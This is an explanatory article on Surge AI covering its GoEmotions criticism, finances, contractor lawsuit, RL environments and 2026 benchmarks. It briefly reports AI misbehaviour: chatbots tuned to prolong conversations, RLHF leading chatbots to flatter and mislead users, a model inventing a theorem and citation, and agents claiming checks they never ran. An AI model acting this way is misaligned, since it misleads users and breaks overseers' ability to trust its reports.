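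The sample was big enough, since with 308 errors in 1,000, chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points either way. The weakness is that Surge sells a competing service, chose the test and had its own workers judge the answers. In its post, Surge didn't define a "strong error" or say how many people judged each comment and how often they agreed. It also didn't say whether it used every label in the dataset or only those that at least two of Google's labellers had chosen. Demszky and colleagues trained their own model only on the second kind, which would have excluded one person's odd choice. Labels that several people agreed on can still be wrong, though, because three people who don't know a piece of slang can all misread it the same way.

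A fairer test would have had outsiders judge Google's and Surge's labels for the same comments without knowing which were which. Surge says it relabelled the dataset with heavy Reddit users from the United States, so it had the labels for such a test, but the post gives no error rate for them. Surge's labels would have had some errors too. Three or more of Google's labellers agreed on an emotion for only 31% of comments, which suggests that people often read the same comment differently.

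Surge's criticism has some independent support. *Google Emotions*, a worked example for software that finds doubtful labels, looks only at "excitement". It quickly turns up "Woot woot!" without that label and "The old bear" with it, and concludes that bad labels are fairly easy to find. Because it searches for suspicious cases, it can't give an overall error rate. It also credits Google's team with a genuine effort and doubts that a "pure label" for emotion exists. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022) repeated Surge's 30% figure without checking it, but disagreed about the cause, arguing that the labellers had an impossible task.

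No public reply to Surge from Google or the dataset's creators is known. But the creators, Demszky and colleagues, had addressed part of the criticism two years earlier. They defended their choice of labellers by citing research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in broadly similar ways. That research was about tone of voice, so it provides little evidence about whether people understand written slang. At the end of their paper, they warned that using only labellers from India probably affected the labels, and added that some emotions might need more context.

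Surge didn't report in its post whether a model trained on the corrected labels did better, which would have directly tested Chen's 2020 claim about relabelling. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which a language model revised suspicious labels in three emotion datasets. It changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions comments, and the classifier trained on the revised data improved slightly. The same method made results worse on one of the other two datasets. These changes are too few to show what correcting thousands of labels would do.

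## Running Surge AI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after Surge's GoEmotions post, and AI developers were soon buying far more human judgements. By 2024 Surge's revenue had reached $1.2 billion, according to the Forbes profile on QOSHE.

### Revenue, staff and ownership

The $1.2 billion figure seems to come from Surge itself. Contrary Research writes that Surge "reported" it, and Chen told Lenny's Podcast the number was more than $1 billion. *Surge AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives $1.2 billion as Sacra's own estimate of "annualized" revenue, which usually means a projection from a shorter period. Surge doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't check the figure, and it hasn't released a more recent one.

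Sacra attributes most of the growth to about 12 AI labs. According to Contrary, Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. If Google was already spending that much in 2024, the two companies accounted for at least a fifth of Surge's revenue. Contrary also lists the US Army and Air Force as customers, and says that Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors.

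The staff counts differ because they include different people, and all three could be right. Chen's "under 100" refers to employees in 2024. Sacra counts 130 full-time employees in a profile that covers 2025, and Forbes counts 250 people, including part-time staff and consultants. Revenue per head is $12 million on a staff of 100 and $4.8 million on a staff of 250, but neither figure is a good measure of efficiency, because contractors do most of the labelling.

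Forbes estimated in September 2025 that Surge was worth $24 billion and that Chen owned about 75% of it, a stake worth $18 billion. No investor had paid a price that would confirm the estimate. Surge was then in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Contrary says that part of the money would have bought shares from employees, and that nobody had announced a completed round by August 2026. Chen told Every in June 2026 that Surge had no venture capital investors. Sacra lists $1 billion of funding under 2025, probably because it counted the talks as a finished deal.

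### Contractors and the lawsuit

Surge finds its contractors through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. AI Engineer, which runs technical conferences, traces the usual figure of more than a million contractors to an estimate Chen made in 2025. Sacra says Surge has about 50,000 "expert contractors".

A million people can't all be working regularly. Data Annotation advertised at least $25 an hour in August 2026. If Surge had paid out its entire 2024 revenue at that rate, a million people would have averaged 48 hours of work that year. Split among 50,000 people, it would have paid for 960 hours each, or about half a full-time job. The million is probably closer to the number of people who have ever signed up or done a task.

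In May 2025 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action against Surge in San Francisco Superior Court, naming Chen as a defendant. According to Contrary, the suit accuses Surge of treating employees as independent contractors to avoid giving them benefits such as holidays and health insurance. It claims "millions" in unpaid wages, which the workers' lawyers called "wage theft on a massive scale". Surge says the suit is "without merit". The case was still open in August 2026, and no ruling or settlement had become public by November.

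California generally treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade of the same kind. There are exemptions, but the second condition looks hard to meet for a company that sells human judgements. Surge's quality control could also count against it. Contrary describes entry tests, hidden quizzes, manual review and performance-monitoring software, which the workers could present as control. In Surge's favour, the workers work remotely on their own devices. If Surge lost, it might have to bear many of the costs it now avoids by using contractors.

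### Bootstrapping, rivals and publicity

Chen told Forbes that he had "always hated the Silicon Valley status game". He also argues that companies that raise a lot of venture capital feel they have to spend it, and hire too many people. Forbes contrasted Surge with Scale AI, its best-known rival, which had four times as many staff and less revenue. Chen told Every that Surge can plan for the long term because, without investors, it has no board expecting rising numbers every month and no next funding round to prepare for.

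Surge shows that a company in this market can grow very large without investors. But it had the unusual advantage of paying customers almost from the start, so a company that needs years of research before its first sale couldn't copy its approach. Surge also still faces short-term pressure from its customers, since a few large labs supply much of its revenue and can easily switch suppliers. One drawback of bootstrapping, as the 2025 talks show, is that employees have had no outside investors to sell their shares to.

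Some venture-backed rivals have since published large numbers, which Contrary collects:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue for 2024 |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Gross annualised revenue, mid-2026 |
| Handshake's AI business | $1 billion | Gross annualised revenue, 2026 |
| micro1 | $500 million | Gross annualised revenue, August 2026 |

Gross annualised revenue typically means a recent month's billings multiplied by 12, before subtracting what the company pays its contractors. For a fast-growing company, it can be far more than the company has taken in. micro1's figure rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. If it rose steadily, micro1 billed about $200 million over those months.

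Mercor's $2 billion therefore doesn't show that it has ever had a bigger year than Surge. Mercor may well be bigger now, but Surge's 2026 revenue is unknown. Mercor has raised $483 million since its founding in 2023, so overtaking Surge would be some evidence that outside money helps. micro1 has raised only $41.6 million.

Surge said very little about its business until 2025. According to Contrary, in 2023 the company didn't answer questions about whether it owned Data Annotation and blamed its secrecy on clients' demands for confidentiality. Chen later said instead that Surge had been too busy to discuss its work. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and The Information responded with a profile describing Surge as larger than Scale. Chen spoke to Inc. magazine that month, to Forbes by September, and to Lenny's Podcast later in the year. In *The Seer*, the print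 version of the Forbes profile, Liu (2025) wrote that Chen had decided to "make his voice heard".

The timing also suited Surge commercially. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale after the Meta deal, according to Contrary, so several of the industry's largest buyers needed other suppliers. Surge's funding talks began within weeks. Chen may also have wanted to influence the debate about AI, which most of his later interviews discuss more than Surge's services.

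### From comparing answers to simulated offices

For the first two years after ChatGPT's release, much of Surge's work was RLHF, and its workers explained the choices they made. Developers then began building agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as email and a web browser. According to Contrary, Surge had a separate group for RL environments by September 2025 and was marketing them as its biggest product by August 2026. Chen told Every that environments resemble the way people will use agents, but that a model first has to learn basics such as following instructions.

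His example is a request to update a company's revenue forecast for 2026. The model gets perhaps 30 PDFs and 20 Word documents, along with access to tools like Google Drive and Slack. Chen gives no amounts or scoring rule, so those below are invented:

1. The model searches the files and finds an email that forecasts $40 million.
2. A later email from the same person admits a mistake and changes the forecast to $36 million. The model will find it only if it keeps looking after it already has a plausible answer.
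3. The model works out that the second email replaces the first and edits the forecast.
4. Software checks the edited file and gives a reward for $36 million but none for $40 million.
5. The model repeats the task many times. If two attempts out of eight find the correction, training makes the choices in those two more likely.

In an RLHF comparison, a rater might see only two finished forecasts that look equally tidy, and would have to search the files to know which was right. In an environment, people do that work in advance by writing the emails, planting the mistake and deciding what earns the reward.

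Chen also told Every that training on this kind of office work made a model better at coding, even though the environment had no coding tools. Surge AI's *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* reports that a model trained on 363 office tasks scored 5.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software. Surge attributes the gain to keeping track of the goal and checking the result, which both kinds of work require. So far the evidence comes from Surge, which sells the environments, but if other researchers reproduce the result, environments will be worth more to developers than the tasks in them suggest.

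### Engagement and quick votes

An environment trains a model well only if its scoring rule rewards the right things, and Chen thinks many AI developers reward the wrong ones. He told Every that his "big worry" is chatbots designed to keep people talking. He once spent about 20 rounds polishing an unimportant email because the model kept producing good suggestions. A newer Claude model told him after about three turns to stop and send it. Another model, which he didn't name, ended its advice about Tokyo by offering "one weird trick that locals do to stay warm". He argues that developers who measure session length will avoid building a model that ends conversations, because sessions would get shorter.

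Chen makes a similar complaint about LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers. He says voters spend two seconds on it and choose whatever looks flashier. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes an answer with an omission that such a voter could miss. Anna, who had moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about August 2027, because she has to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale.

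This is Chen's 2014 argument against click-through rate, applied to chatbots. He had worked on recommendations and advertising for years, and he still uses Facebook as his comparison. He told Every that Facebook could have encouraged friends to meet in person but kept them scrolling instead. Since the criticism dates back to 2014, he is unlikely to have invented it to promote Surge's current products.

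His evidence is thin, however. It is mostly anecdotes and what he has heard about the labs' goals, and he cites no measurement of how long LM Arena voters take. His interviewer, Dan Shipper, said he hadn't noticed ChatGPT or Claude behaving this way. Shipper attributed this to chatbots learning what people say they want, rather than only what they look at, as social media do.

Chen also has a financial interest in this argument. If quick votes mislead developers, they need slower judgements from experts, which Surge sells, and the model he praised for ending a conversation comes from one of Surge's customers. Paying people doesn't solve the problem by itself. Contrary cites research from February 2026 in which badly run RLHF made chatbots flatter and mislead users. A good test would be to train one copy of a model on quick public votes and another on expert judgements, then have people with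 no stake in the result compare them on work whose quality they can check.

### The 2026 benchmarks

Chen also responds to bad measurement by publishing better tests. He co-authored at least three in 2026, including Riemann-Bench, a successor to GSM8K (misspelled "RemindBench" in Every's transcript). *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 25 research-level problems from mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates. The problems often took their authors weeks to solve, and two other experts then had to solve each one without seeing the author's solution. Every problem has a single exact answer, so software can mark it. Surge keeps the set private to stop developers from training on it.

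The published example is a problem that involves counting certain algebraic structures built from infinite series. An expert estimated that solving it would take 40 to 50 hours. One model replaced the problem's theory with an unrelated one, invented a theorem and a reference to support it, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which was far off.

Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times on every problem. The score is the share of correct runs, so 6% means about 150 correct answers out of 2,500. No model reached 10%, and the paper concluded that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities".

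That conclusion was largely a product of the test conditions. Surge AI later disclosed in a note on its blog that it had stopped each attempt after an hour. It removed the limit, reran the models at times when they were performing more stably, and got much higher scores. The table compares the original results with the October 2026 leaderboard on Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* page, for the models that appear in both:

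| Model | At release | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.2 also moved from joint last to first among these models. The time limit may not explain the whole increase, because the reasoning settings may also have differed. Still, this was an awkward mistake for a company that sells measurement, since the paper had described the models as "unconstrained" and its setup section didn't mention a time limit.

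Newer models have scored much higher. By 30 October 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol led with 74.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.6%. All the scores on the leaderboard are multiples of 0.8%, as five attempts at each of the 25 problems would produce, so Surge seems to have stopped making 100 attempts at each. With so few problems, the small gaps between the leaders mean little.

Chen co-authored two more benchmarks, on office work and programming. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests AI agents on 70 requests about spreadsheets, such as finding the tenancies whose rent will soon change. One model missed three tenancies because the relevant clauses were on another tab, where a filter hid one of them. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 tasks written by senior software engineers. An agent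 can fail even if its code works, for example by claiming to have run a check it didn't run. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 52.2%.

An agent can get most of the work right and still score this low. An answer in GDP.xlsx has to meet all of its criteria, about 11 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 40% of attempts. The experts also built the tasks in both benchmarks around work that AI models had already failed, so an employer can't use the scores to estimate how often an agent would fail on ordinary work. The scores are more useful for comparing models.

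AI developers use Surge's benchmarks to report on their new models. In its June 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of its new models, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 55.0% on Riemann-Bench without tools or web search, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, Surge's test of reading documents. Contrary says that OpenAI cited GDP.pdf when it released GPT-5.6, and considers such citations the clearest outside evidence of Surge's standing.

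They do show that leading labs consider the tests hard enough to be worth reporting. But Anthropic is a Surge customer, it chose which results to publish, and its own models came first on both tests. Surge also benefits when a lab adopts one of its benchmarks, because it can sell training data that targets the weaknesses the benchmark reveals.

A citation doesn't show that the answer keys are correct, either. Vendrow and colleagues could find faulty problems in GSM8K because anyone can download it. Surge keeps all of Riemann-Bench and 67 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also keeps outsiders from checking them for mistakes.
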